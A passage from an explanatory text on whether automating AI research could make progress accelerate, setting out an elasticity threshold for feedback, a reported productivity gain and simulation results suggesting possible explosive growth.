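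Whether the feedback is strong enough today is an empirical question that the random graph does not help answer. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without more staff or compute if the total elasticity of algorithmic improvements with respect to the current level of algorithms is above one, and the effect dies out if it is below one. With their rough figures, acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate a rise of about 9 per cent per point since early 2025, based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, though they consider that reported gain too high. They also think the effect has been getting stronger. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues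 (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include feedback through the wider economy. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
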